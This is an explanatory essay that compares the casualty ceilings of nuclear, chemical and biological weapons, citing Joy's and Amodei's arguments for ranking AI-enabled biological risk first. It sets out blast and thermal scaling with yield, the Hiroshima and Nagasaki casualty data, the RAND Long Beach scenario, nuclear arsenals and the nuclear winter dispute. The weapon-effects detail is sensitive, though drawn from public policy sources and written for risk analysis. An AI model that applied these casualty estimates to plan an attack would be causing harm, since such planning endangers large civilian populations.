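# Casualty ceilings of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the priority given to AI-enabled biological risk

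## What is being compared, and what a casualty ceiling means

Governments group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together because each could in principle kill large numbers of people. But the four work in quite different ways, and this affects how the number of deaths grows as an attacker uses more of the weapon. Destroying a second city with nuclear weapons takes a second bomb, whereas a contagious disease can spread there by itself. Because of this difference, some people who work on AI safety put biological weapons ahead of the others when deciding which kinds of AI misuse to guard against.

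### The four kinds of weapon

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei and, in larger designs, also by fusing light ones. Its yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons or megatons of TNT equivalent (thousands or millions of tons of conventional explosive). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Nuclear weapons kill through blast, heat, radiation and fallout, the radioactive dust that settles afterwards, mostly downwind. The United States used two of them against Japan in August 1945, and no one has used one in war since.

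A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union briefly tested such weapons, but no state is publicly known to have mass-produced or used them. They would mainly contaminate land and frighten people rather than kill them, so they play little part in arguments about very large death tolls.

Chemical weapons are poisons such as chlorine, mustard agent and the nerve agent sarin. Armies used them widely in the First World War. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. A poison does not multiply in its victims, so the amount an attacker has made sets an upper limit on the number of people it can harm.

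Biological weapons use living organisms, viruses or toxins to cause disease. For estimating deaths, they fall into two groups. Transmissible agents, such as the smallpox and influenza viruses, spread from person to person. Non-transmissible agents harm the people exposed to them but rarely or never spread between people. The standard example is the anthrax bacterium. People who inhale its spores can die, but they almost never infect anyone else. Toxins are also non-transmissible. They count as biological because living things make them, but they act as poisons in the body.

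Contagiousness is a matter of degree. Plague usually reaches people through flea bites but can pass directly between them when it infects the lungs. The important threshold is whether the basic reproduction number, or R0, the average number of people each case infects, is above one. If the contrast in death tolls is real, it separates biological agents above this threshold from those below it, and anthrax has more in common with sarin than with smallpox.

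### One device, one attack, a whole war

A casualty ceiling is the largest death toll that one use of a weapon could plausibly cause. It can be higher than the toll of the worst use so far, which may have been small by luck. It can also be far higher than the average toll, because a weapon that fails nineteen times out of twenty could still kill a very large number of people when it works.

The trouble lies in the words "one use", which can refer to three scales:

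- One device: a single nuclear warhead, or a single release of a chemical or biological agent.
- One attack: everything that one attacker does in a single operation, which may involve several devices.
- A whole war: all the uses by all sides, together with what follows from them, such as famine.

The casualty ceiling for nuclear weapons depends greatly on whether it refers to a single warhead or a whole war. The United States and Russia each hold more than 3,000 warheads, so the effects of one warhead imply little about the effects of a war between them. Casualties from chemical weapons also rise with the number of devices used. The number of releases matters much less for a transmissible agent, because one release that starts a self-sustaining epidemic exposes the same population that ten would, and the other nine add little to the total number of people infected.

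A pandemic has a much higher casualty ceiling than a single nuclear warhead, but it is not obvious whether its ceiling is higher than that of an exchange of thousands of warheads. Anyone who claims that pathogens can kill more people than nuclear weapons should therefore specify whether the comparison is with a single weapon or a nuclear war.

The quantity of a transmissible agent released does not limit the number of people it can kill. Writers sometimes call the possible toll "unbounded", which is accurate only in this sense, because no weapon can kill more people than are alive, a little over eight billion, and most epidemics end long before they reach everyone. Deaths from a nuclear explosion equal the number of people within its reach multiplied by the share of them who die, and the energy of the explosion limits that reach. Deaths from an epidemic equal the size of the population through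 which it can spread, multiplied by the share who catch the disease, multiplied by the share of those infected who die, so the starting quantity is not part of the calculation. For example, a hypothetical disease that infected half of eight billion people and killed one in a hundred of those infected would kill 40 million, and the toll would be practically the same whether the epidemic began with one case or a thousand.

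The choice of scale also affects how AI safety researchers rank risks. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) define a catastrophic risk as one that affects about 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people today) and is geographically widespread, but still allows eventual recovery. They reserve "existential" for outcomes from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Their examples of possible future catastrophes include nuclear war, rather than the use of a single bomb, and engineered pandemics.

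Their historical examples should also be read with some caution. One is the 1918 influenza pandemic, to which they attribute 50 to 100 million deaths, or between 3% and 6% of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive. The pandemic passes a 10% threshold only if one counts everybody affected, whereas a casualty ceiling uses the stricter measure of deaths.

### The argument in three claims

With these terms in place, the case for putting biology first comes down to three claims:

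1. The yield of a nuclear device, and the means of delivering it, cap the number of people whom that device can kill.
2. No comparable cap applies to a transmissible pathogen, because its spread does not depend on the quantity released.
3. Biological risk therefore deserves priority in AI safety.

The claim about nuclear devices depends on physics and on where people live. It concerns a single device, so it could be correct without showing anything about the casualty ceiling of a nuclear war. The claim about pathogens is epidemiological. Even if it is correct, how many people a real epidemic could kill remains an open question, because removing one limit on a death toll does not remove the others.

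The claim about priority does not follow from the factual claims about yields and epidemics alone. It also needs premises about likelihood and about AI, which need evidence of their own. A high ceiling is compatible with a very low probability, and a planner would usually want to reduce expected deaths, which weight each possible toll by its probability. A team at an AI company also has limited time, and the best use of that time depends on how far AI changes the chance of each kind of attack. If an AI system made no difference to biological attacks, the team would have no reason to work on them, however many people a pandemic could kill.

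### Joy's self-replicating technologies

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist, published much of this reasoning in *Wired* magazine as early as April 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology posed a different threat from earlier technologies because robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could all copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, whereas one self-copying machine could become many and get out of control. The Register (2000), a technology news site that covered the essay in March 2000, also identified destructive self-replication as his main concern.

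Joy got the idea partly from his own work. He had spent 25 years on computer networks, where a message that triggers further messages can multiply without limit, but the worst result is a disabled machine or network. Replication in the physical world could do far greater damage. He also drew on Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* had popularised nanotechnology. Drexler had warned that "replicators", tiny machines, might spread like pollen and overwhelm the living world, when people already had "trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies". Joy's chief fear about genetic engineering was narrower, that someone would gain the power to create a "White Plague". He took the name from a Frank Herbert novel in which a bereaved molecular biologist releases a contagious disease, and he thought that this might happen through military action, terrorism or accident.

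Joy grouped the biological weapons of the twentieth century with nuclear and chemical weapons because governments had developed all of them and the programmes tended to require large-scale activities. He contrasted all three with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he expected to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote.

Joy argues in the essay that replication raises the number of people a single release could kill, and that access raises the number of people who could carry out an attack. These arguments are separable, and only the first bears on casualty ceilings. It also fits poorly with the way he sorted the weapons, because a smallpox virus copies itself in its victims whoever releases it and in whichever century. If weapons are sorted by whether they replicate, transmissible agents from the old state programmes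 belong with the new technologies, while anthrax and toxins belong with nuclear weapons. Joy came close to conceding this when he praised the United States for giving up biological weapons. His reason was that they took enormous effort to create but others could then easily duplicate them.

Joy suggested that getting rid of all but 100 of the world's nuclear weapons would eliminate the threat of extinction from them, and he put the destructive power of the remaining 100 at roughly that of the Second World War. His reasoning assumes that the nuclear danger depends on the size of the arsenal. The figure of 100 is open to dispute, but the reasoning does not apply to a transmissible agent, because cutting a stockpile of it by 99% would leave the casualty ceiling about where it was.

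He thought it quite likely that general-purpose "assemblers", machines able to build almost anything molecule by molecule, would arrive within twenty years, but they have not. Pathogens already replicate without any technological breakthrough, which may be why the later version of the argument is mostly about biology.

### Amodei's statement on biology

The most prominent current version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, he wrote that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about" since biological weapons could do enormous damage and are hard to stop. He thought that a major attack could cause casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

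Amodei drew explicitly on Joy's *Wired* essay. He recalled reading it when it came out and said it had a profound impact on him, although he found it too pessimistic and rejected its proposal to give up whole areas of technology. He quoted a long passage in shortened form, keeping the sentences about small groups who need no large facilities but dropping the one in which Joy described the destruction as "hugely amplified by the power of self-replication". The remaining argument is about access, and Amodei developed it into a worry that AI could give the abilities of a trained virologist to someone who has the motive to kill but lacks the skill.

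Amodei also cites replication as a reason why defence is hard. Biological agents "spread rapidly on their own", he wrote, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across large numbers of people, usually after much of the damage is done. He noted that neither the sarin attack in Tokyo nor the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States involved a contagious agent. In the best-known chemical and biological attacks by individuals and small groups, the quantity released limited the toll, so these attacks are poor evidence that the ceiling for a transmissible agent is either high or low.

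Amodei gave biology less priority than the quotation suggests when it stands alone. He was ranking the ways in which individuals or small groups might use AI to cause destruction, and he placed biology above cyberattacks, which he thought much less likely to kill people and perhaps easier to defend against. In the next part of the essay, he wrote that misuse of AI to seize power was probably a substantially greater worry. He also considered likelihood as well as severity. He thought an attack unlikely to happen as soon as one became widely possible, but considered the risk serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

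He has kept to this ranking since, though he does not expect the danger he ranks highest to come first. The Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow* reports that a later post of his on AI policy treated cybersecurity threats as already present and biological ones as likely to come next. On 23 September 2026, he proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the UN Security Council, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*.

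Amodei's January essay does not compare nuclear and biological death tolls. It only mentions nuclear technology among the other areas to which much of his reasoning applies. Casualties in the millions would not distinguish a biological attack from nuclear war, which could also kill millions. The essay therefore clearly supports the claim about pathogens and a limited form of the claim about priority, but the claim about nuclear weapons comes from Joy's sentence about the bomb that explodes only once.

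## Why a single nuclear explosion has a limited death toll

A nuclear explosion, like an epidemic, begins with something that multiplies. Neutrons are uncharged particles found in the nucleus, or core, of an atom. When a neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Physicists call this a chain reaction and count its growth in generations, much as epidemiologists count successive rounds of infection.

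### The chain reaction stays inside the device

In *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the US government's textbook on the subject, Glasstone and Dolan (1977) calculate how many neutrons from each split uranium-235 nucleus carry on the chain reaction. Each split releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. About 0.5 of these escape or go into other reactions, which leaves two to carry on the chain. This number is the counterpart of R0 in an epidemic, and the chain grows only if it is above one.

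The number of neutrons after n generations is N = N₀ × e^(xn), where N₀ is the starting number and x is the net gain in neutrons per split. The gain is about one, because each split uses up one neutron and releases two that go on to cause further splits. The formula treats growth as continuous, so the number of neutrons rises by a factor of about 2.7 in each generation rather than exactly doubling. Starting from one neutron, it takes about 51 generations to release 0.1 kiloton of energy and about 58 to release 100 kilotons. A 100-kiloton explosion therefore releases 99.9% of its energy in the last seven generations. Each generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so those seven take about 0.07 millionths of a second.

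After about half a millionth of a second, the chain reaction stops abruptly because the material is so hot that it expands rapidly and neutrons escape more easily. Much of the fuel never splits. A 20-kiloton explosion splits only 2.5 pounds of uranium or plutonium, but the weapon has to contain more than that, and the rest ends up in the debris.

A nuclear chain reaction needs nuclei that split easily, and there are practically none outside the device. Neutrons that leave the device can injure people, but they do not start new chain reactions in air, buildings or bodies. The chain reaction is over before the blast reaches anyone. An epidemic keeps growing after the release by spreading among people who can catch the disease, although it too can end before it has reached everyone.

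The same is true of weapons that get part of their energy from fusion, because the fusion fuel is also inside the device. According to Glasstone and Dolan, splitting every nucleus in a pound of uranium or plutonium would release as much energy as 8,000 tons of TNT, and fusing every nucleus in a pound of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would release as much energy as 26,000 tons. These amounts are fixed, so a builder who wants more energy has to add more material.

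### How the area of destruction grows with yield

Once the device has flown apart, its energy thins out as it spreads. When a fission weapon explodes in the air at an ordinary altitude, about half its energy goes into blast and about 35% into heat. The remaining 15% is nuclear radiation, two-thirds of which comes gradually from radioactive debris.

Blast follows a simple rule. The distance at which the blast wave reaches a given pressure is proportional to the cube root of the yield:

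D = D₁ × W^(1/3)

Here W is the yield in kilotons and D₁ is the distance for a one-kiloton explosion. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume, and a volume eight times as large has only twice the radius. The number of people within reach depends on the area of ground covered, which grows with the square of the radius and therefore with the yield to the power two-thirds. Glasstone and Dolan report that full-scale tests confirmed the distance rule for yields up to and including the megaton range.

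A one-megaton weapon has 67 times the yield of the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, but its blast reaches only about four times as far (the cube root of 67 is 4.06) and covers about 16 times the area. *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (Charles Meade and Roger Molander, RAND, 2006) estimates that a 10-kiloton air burst would destroy most buildings within about one mile. Scaling from that estimate gives radii of roughly 1.1 miles for 15 kilotons and 4.6 miles for one megaton, or areas of about 4 and 68 square miles.

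Each additional kiloton destroys less area than the one before. Doubling the area destroyed takes 2.8 times the yield. Sixty-seven 15-kiloton bombs, spaced well apart, would destroy about four times the area that a single one-megaton bomb does, with about the same total yield.

Burns scale differently with yield, in a way that makes large weapons somewhat worse. Glasstone and Dolan's chapter on thermal radiation explains that heat from the fireball spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. In perfectly transparent air, the distance at which skin receives a given amount of heat would grow with the square root of the yield, and the area would grow in proportion to the yield. The megaton weapon would then burn people over 67 times the area, rather than 16 times. The true factor is lower because air absorbs and scatters some of the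 heat, especially in fog or industrial haze. Large explosions also deliver their heat more slowly, over more than 20 seconds at 10 megatons compared with less than half a second at one kiloton, and the same amount of heat does less damage when it arrives slowly.

Glasstone and Dolan put moderately severe burns as far as 12 miles from a one-megaton explosion on a fairly clear day. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a text by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts blistering burns at about six miles and says the distance depends heavily on the weather. Both distances exceed the 4.6 miles within which the blast would destroy most buildings, so a calculation based on blast alone probably undercounts the victims of a large weapon. But thermal radiation travels in straight lines, and a wall or even clothing can stop much of it.

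Fallout depends less on yield than on how high the weapon explodes. If the fireball does not touch the ground, the radioactive debris disperses in the atmosphere and does little immediate harm below. The fireball of a one-megaton weapon grows to about 1.1 miles across, so the weapon must explode at least 2,850 feet up to keep the fireball off the ground. If it explodes lower, the debris fuses with particles of earth that soon fall back, and this contamination can injure people far beyond the blast.

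Fallout is the effect of a nuclear explosion that most resembles an epidemic, since it spreads and keeps harming people after the attack, but it only weakens with time. Seven hours after the explosion, the fission products are about a tenth as radioactive as they were at one hour, and after two days they are about a hundredth as radioactive. People who can shelter for those two days avoid much of the dose, whereas a contagious disease may have infected more people by then than on the day of its release.

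A single device cannot produce both its widest blast and its heaviest fallout, because the heaviest fallout comes from a burst at ground level, which reduces the reach of the blast. Meade and Molander estimate that the immediate effects of a ground burst are about half those of a burst at the height that maximizes them. Adding the worst case for blast to the worst case for fallout would therefore set the casualty ceiling too high.

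### From area to deaths

To turn an area into a number of deaths, one can draw rings around ground zero, the point directly below the explosion, and multiply each ring's area by its population density and by the share of people in it who die. The only direct evidence comes from Japan. Glasstone and Dolan's chapter on biological effects gives these figures for civilians, to which the last column adds the share killed:

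| City and distance from ground zero | People | People per square mile | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 0 to 0.6 mile | 31,200 | 25,800 | 26,700 | 86% |
| Hiroshima, 0.6 to 1.6 miles | 144,800 | 22,700 | 39,600 | 27% |
| Hiroshima, 1.6 to 3.1 miles | 80,300 | 3,500 | 1,700 | 2% |
| Nagasaki, 0 to 0.6 mile | 30,900 | 25,500 | 27,300 | 88% |
| Nagasaki, 0.6 to 1.6 miles | 27,700 | 4,400 | 9,500 | 34% |
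| Nagasaki, 1.6 to 3.1 miles | 115,200 | 5,100 | 1,300 | 1% |

In both cities, the share of people killed fell from almost nine in ten near the centre to one or two in a hundred beyond 1.6 miles. Glasstone and Dolan expect the same pattern from any nuclear explosion, though the distance at which the share drops sharply depends on the yield. This drop limits how many people one explosion can kill. Nearly everyone who died at Hiroshima was within 1.6 miles of ground zero, and people farther out were mostly safe no matter how many had died closer in.

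The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, with a yield that Arms Control Today (2020) puts at about 21 kilotons, but it killed fewer people. Within 0.6 mile, the two cities had almost the same number of inhabitants and deaths. Practically the whole difference of 30,000 deaths comes from the middle ring, where Hiroshima had five times as many people, although the share killed there was higher at Nagasaki. If as many people had lived in Nagasaki's middle ring as in Hiroshima's, and the share killed at Nagasaki had stayed the same, the bomb would have killed about 78,000 people rather than 38,000.

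Terrain and fire also mattered. Hiroshima is on a flat delta, while mountain ridges shielded parts of Nagasaki. Fire destroyed about four times as much ground in Hiroshima as in Nagasaki, although the Hiroshima bomb was smaller. A difference that large could easily outweigh the effect of a modest change in yield.

The share killed depends heavily on where people are when the weapon explodes. In Hiroshima, school staff and pupils who were outdoors had an even chance of surviving at 1.3 miles from ground zero. For those indoors, the distance was 0.45 mile, and for the occupants of concrete buildings it was 0.12 mile. The attacks on Japan came in August, when people wore light clothes that gave little protection from burns. Glasstone and Dolan think that more people in the middle ring would have lived if they had been treated immediately. Such treatment might not be available after a modern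 attack. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the whole United States could treat one or two thousand severe burn cases, while a single weapon could cause more than ten thousand.

Glasstone and Dolan's totals of 68,000 dead at Hiroshima and 38,000 at Nagasaki are at the low end of the published range, partly because they leave out an unknown number of military personnel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nagasaki* (2016) gives 45,000 to 75,000 deaths at Nagasaki in the immediate aftermath. The highest commonly used figures, which count deaths up to the end of 1945, are about 140,000 for Hiroshima and 80,000 for Nagasaki. Nobody is likely to settle the question, because UCLA's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Death Toll* points out that the chaos after the bombings made orderly counting impossible.

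A bomb of that size could kill more people than even the highest of these estimates. Evacuations had cut Hiroshima's population from a wartime peak of 380,000 to about 245,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a text by the US Strategic Bombing Survey. At the peak, the same bomb might have killed about 50% more people.

Other cities are denser still. The British Mission to Japan calculated that the two bombs would have killed an average of 65,000 people each in a city with 45 inhabitants per acre, or about 29,000 per square mile, which was typical of central London boroughs. Sturdier British houses and better rescue services would have lowered this figure, but probably by no more than a quarter. Manhattan had about 69,000 residents per square mile in 1970, and more people during working hours. If deaths rose in proportion to density, the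 same bomb would kill about 155,000 residents there, without allowing for the protection of concrete and steel buildings.

### A 10-kiloton explosion at Long Beach

The RAND study by Meade and Molander is a useful check for a modern city. They supposed that terrorists hid a 10-kiloton bomb in a shipping container and that it exploded on a pier in the Port of Long Beach, California, shortly after unloading. They took the bomb's effects from Glasstone and Dolan, modelled the fallout with publicly available software and regional wind data, and combined the results with figures on where people lived in the Los Angeles area.

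They estimated that the blast and radiation poisoning would kill about 60,000 people, either at once or soon afterwards. Fallout made of water and sediment from the harbour would expose another 150,000 to hazardous levels of radiation. It would make about 500 square kilometres uninhabitable for 10 to 20 years, and two to three million people would need to move. They put the early costs at around $1 trillion.

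Radiation probably accounts for a large part of those deaths. Meade and Molander estimate that a surface burst of this size would destroy most buildings within about 0.6 mile. A circle of that radius covers 1.1 square miles, and 60,000 people could fit inside it only if the docks were twice as crowded as the centre of Hiroshima. The role of radiation makes the cap harder to estimate, because deaths from fallout depend on the wind and on how quickly people take shelter or leave, and both are harder to predict than the reach of a blast wave. The figure of 60,000 also includes only early deaths. Some of the 150,000 exposed people might die later, depending on their treatment.

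Meade and Molander present this attack as a plausible scenario, not a prediction, and say that nobody can calculate its probability. They warn that their results are sensitive to how many people live near the explosion and under the fallout. The same bomb could well kill more people in a business district at midday, which is more crowded than a port, so 60,000 is better read as one realistic outcome than as a ceiling. It is still of the same order as the tolls at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the circumstances were very different.

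### How large a single device could be

All these estimates assume a given yield, and the claim that one device has a limited death toll would be weak if yields could rise indefinitely. Fusion weapons have no known physical limit on yield. History News Network's *The Untold Story of the World's Biggest Nuclear Bomb* recounts that, before the first atomic bomb was finished, scientists in the United States had already reasoned that a fusion weapon could be scaled up.

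The largest nuclear bomb ever tested, later known as Tsar Bomba, was exploded by the Soviet Union over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961. It yielded about 50 megatons, and its designers had planned for a maximum of 100. According to Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, the bomb was the size of a small school bus, and the bomber had to carry it slung underneath. Wellerstein writes that the fireball alone was nearly six miles across, enough to cover the urban core of Washington or San Francisco.

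The British figure of 65,000 deaths allows a rough estimate of how many people such weapons could kill in a city. If a bomb of about 15 kilotons kills that many at 29,000 inhabitants per square mile, and deaths rise in proportion to the area of the blast, a one-megaton weapon would kill about 16 times as many, or roughly a million. A 50-megaton weapon has more than 3,300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb but would cover only about 220 times the area, which gives about 14 million deaths.

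But the figure of 14 million holds only if the city is large enough. The zone that extended 1.6 miles from ground zero at Hiroshima would extend about 24 miles. Filling it at the same density would take about 50 million people, more than live in any city. Much of the destruction would fall on suburbs, farmland or water, so the blast would kill well under 14 million. Burns and fallout could raise the toll by an amount that depends on the weather and the height of the explosion. This crude estimate suggests a casualty ceiling in the millions for a single device of the largest kind ever exploded. A war between nuclear powers could kill many more people through escalation and through nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

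Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to build much larger bombs. At a secret meeting in July 1954, he told advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two designs, Gnomon at 1,000 megatons and Sundial at 10,000. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the advisory committee, thought the talk was an advertising stunt, and nobody built either weapon.

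Sundial would have had a million times the yield of the Long Beach bomb. If the cube-root rule still held, it would have destroyed most buildings within about 100 miles, an area roughly the size of Austria but only a small fraction of the Earth's surface. That is a big assumption, because the tests that support the rule stop in the megaton range. Fallout was the greater worry, and another member of the committee, Whitman, objected that a weapon of this size would contaminate the earth. If he was right, the argument that one explosion can harm only the people near it fails for a weapon this large, because the fallout would harm people on other continents.

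The death toll from a single device is therefore limited partly by physics and partly by what anyone can build and move. Physics ties the toll to the yield and makes each extra megaton less destructive than the last, but it does not fix the yield itself. The yield is limited by the weight of the weapon, by the aircraft or missile that must carry it, and by the size of cities, since beyond a few tens of megatons the extra blast would kill few additional people. These limits hold firmly for the devices that states have tested, but for a weapon like Sundial they depend on governments continuing to see no use for one.

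## How nuclear war raises the ceiling above that of one device

The limit on what one explosion can do is no limit on nuclear weapons as a whole, because states own thousands of them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI (2026) gives these figures by country:

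| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | none known | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none known | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | none known | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

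These numbers are less certain than they look. The United States and Russia used to publish data on their deployed weapons under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, give the same totals but only 3,912 deployed warheads, which was SIPRI's figure for the year before. The difference hardly affects the casualty ceiling of a war. It matters more that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all Russian or American, are on high alert.

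A nuclear war would probably not use every warhead. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, the National Academies (2025) criticised earlier studies that assumed a state would fire its whole arsenal, and thought it more likely that a state would fire about half. They proposed baselines of 2,000 warheads for a large war between major powers, 400 for a moderate one and 150 for a war between regional powers.

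### Deaths in the first hours

*Plan A*, by Princeton's Science and Global Security program, simulates a war between the United States and Russia that begins in Europe and ends with attacks on cities. The researchers estimated which weapons each side would fire at which targets, and in what order, then calculated the casualties with data from NUKEMAP, Alex Wellerstein's online tool for estimating the effects of nuclear explosions. They estimated that more than 90 million people would be killed or injured within a few hours. The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario* breaks this down into 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured, so reading the total as a death toll would overstate the deaths almost threefold.

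The toll depends heavily on what the weapons hit. In the Princeton Alumni Weekly's account of the Plan A simulation, Russia fires 300 warheads at NATO bases, NATO answers with 180, and casualties reach 2.6 million, or about 5,400 per warhead. By comparison, the single 10-kiloton bomb in the RAND study of Long Beach kills about 60,000 people. Nearly all of Plan A's 90 million casualties come later, as the war escalates and both sides attack cities to hinder each other's recovery. Multiplying the number of warheads by the toll of a bomb on a city would therefore overestimate the deaths in a war fought mainly against military bases.

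However, 34 million is too low an estimate of the ceiling for a whole war, because it includes only people whom the explosions kill quickly. The Arms Control Association notes that fallout and the collapse of medical care would add significantly to the deaths, and that nuclear winter could too.

Governments produced much higher figures during the Cold War. According to the National Security Archive's *335 Million Dead* (2019), an all-out American attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies in 1962 would have killed 335 million people within 72 hours. That was more than a tenth of the roughly 3.1 billion people then alive, enough to pass Grey and Segerie's 10% threshold for a catastrophe on deaths alone. This figure is not directly comparable with Plan A's because it covers three days rather than a few hours and includes China. It also excludes American deaths. The Office of Technology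 Assessment later estimated that a Soviet attack on military, economic and population targets could kill 60 to 88 million Americans.

### From burning cities to famine

All these deaths would occur in or near the countries under attack. To kill billions of people, a nuclear war would have to cause hunger in countries that no warhead had hit. The proposed mechanism is nuclear winter, which involves several steps, each of which could turn out weaker or stronger than assumed in the models.

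The first step is fire. Heat from the fireball can ignite material kilometres away. The blast can put out some flames, but it leaves smouldering rubble and starts new fires in damaged buildings. If a district has enough fuel and the weather is favourable, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sends up a strong column of hot air. With less fuel, the wind is more likely to drive the fire across the ground in a line.

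The smoke then has to reach the stratosphere. In the lower atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground remove it within days or weeks. The stratosphere lies above the weather and its air mixes very little vertically, so soot can stay there for years. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, and this warm air rises and carries the soot higher.

Soot at that height dims the sunlight below. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall declines because less water evaporates from a cooler surface. Joshua Coupe, a climate scientist who modelled a full-scale war, told the Earth science magazine Eos that temperatures would fall to nearly 10°C below the long-term average after two or three years. In the model, sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% and precipitation by about 58%. Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also damage the ozone layer, exposing crops and people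 to more ultraviolet light.

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues extended the calculation to food in a paper in *Nature Food* in August 2022. They used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate world food production after wars that put different amounts of soot into the stratosphere. Their worst case was 150 million tonnes of soot, according to the CBS News report *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*. In that scenario, the calories available from crops fell by about 90% within three to four years, and the climate effects lasted about a decade. A 7% fall in global yields would be larger than any recorded since 1961.

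*El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial*, published by SDP Noticias, reports that about 5.3 billion people, about two-thirds of everyone alive, would not have enough to eat in this worst case. It treats the figure as an estimate of possible deaths under the modelled conditions. For a smaller war that produces about 30 million tonnes of soot, Xia's results imply roughly 1.6 billion deaths from starvation, about 15 times the roughly 110 million from the explosions.

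A war between India and Pakistan might produce about that much soot. If India exploded 100 strategic weapons over cities and Pakistan 150, the fires could release 16 to 36 million tonnes, depending on the yields. Such a war could threaten food supplies on other continents, even though neither country has an arsenal as large as the American or Russian one.

The starvation figures depend on what people would do as well as on how crops would grow. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop, that farmers would not move their crops to warmer places, and that stored food would run out within a year. Governments might do better on all three, and could also divert grain from livestock and biofuels to people. But Xia and colleagues also assumed that the available food would go only to people who could survive on it. If people shared it more evenly, many could eat some of it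 and still starve, so the toll could be higher or lower than estimated.

The smallest case modellers commonly use is five million tonnes of soot. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, reports on a simulation by Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues of a limited nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the disturbance lasted about six years. The tropical rain belt moved south by two to six degrees of latitude. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried with the soot fell in the southern hemisphere.

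This last result suggests that fallout is not only a local effect of one explosion, though the amount that falls in a distant country may be small. The simulation also starts with the five million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, so it estimates the soot's effects but provides no evidence that a war on the border would put that much there.

### How much soot would rise

The main scientific dispute is about this point. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, published *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They used an earlier scenario by Alan Robock of Rutgers and his colleagues, a regional war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, rather than assuming a quantity of soot high in the atmosphere, and put the results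 into a climate model.

In 2014, a university group concluded that a war between India and Pakistan would cause a global nuclear winter. A later group studying a war between the same countries found much less cooling and concluded that it would not. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a dense city.

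Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel to represent the dense cities that such a war would hit. In 2019, Reisner's group responded with further runs. Those with much more fuel produced a firestorm, but very little of its soot reached the stratosphere. The disagreement now also concerned how well the model represented the rise of smoke from an intense fire, which is hard to check because researchers can't run an experiment on the scale of a burning city.

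A third team, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reached a result between the two. They found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, rather than the 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. ZME Science reported that, in the team's simulations, fires in suburbs had little or no effect on the climate, while fires in dense urban areas could cause three times as much cooling as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

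Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists generally predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories generally doubt it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in playing down a danger that would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. The Livermore result also complicates this explanation, because a weapons laboratory published evidence that dense cities could produce enough soot to matter. The laboratories may have the interest Ross describes, but that is not evidence of how much soot a burning city produces. University scientists have commitments too, since some of them campaign for disarmament.

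According to Ross, the two sides mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

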